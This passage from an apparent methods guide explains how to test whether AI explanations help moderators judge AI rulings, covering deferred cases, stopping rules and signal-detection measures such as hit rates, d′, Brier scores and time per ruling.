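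Moderators should also be able to pass a case on, as they often can in real jobs. Participants in *Show me the evidence* could choose to "do more research" and then say whether they thought the AI was wrong or needed more information. Researchers should count these cases separately, because treating them all as rejections would inflate both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate.

The site should end the trial if a style leads to more harm than showing no explanation, given the real error rate and how much weight the site gives each mistake. That comparison requires some weeks without explanations. The site should also end the trial if the new style takes so much longer that moderators have to leave many more rulings unread.

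At every stage with human participants, researchers should report hit and false-alarm rates separately for sound and flawed explanations, along with d′, c and their confidence intervals. If participants state how likely each ruling is to be right, researchers should also report their Brier scores and AUC. Participants' confidence in their own answers is not a substitute for these measures. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, explanations raised people's confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5, while their accuracy went from 49.8% to 48.8%.

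The report should also give the time per ruling and how often people opened the old cases. If researchers publish the individual judgments, a site with a different error rate or different costs can work out which style suits it.
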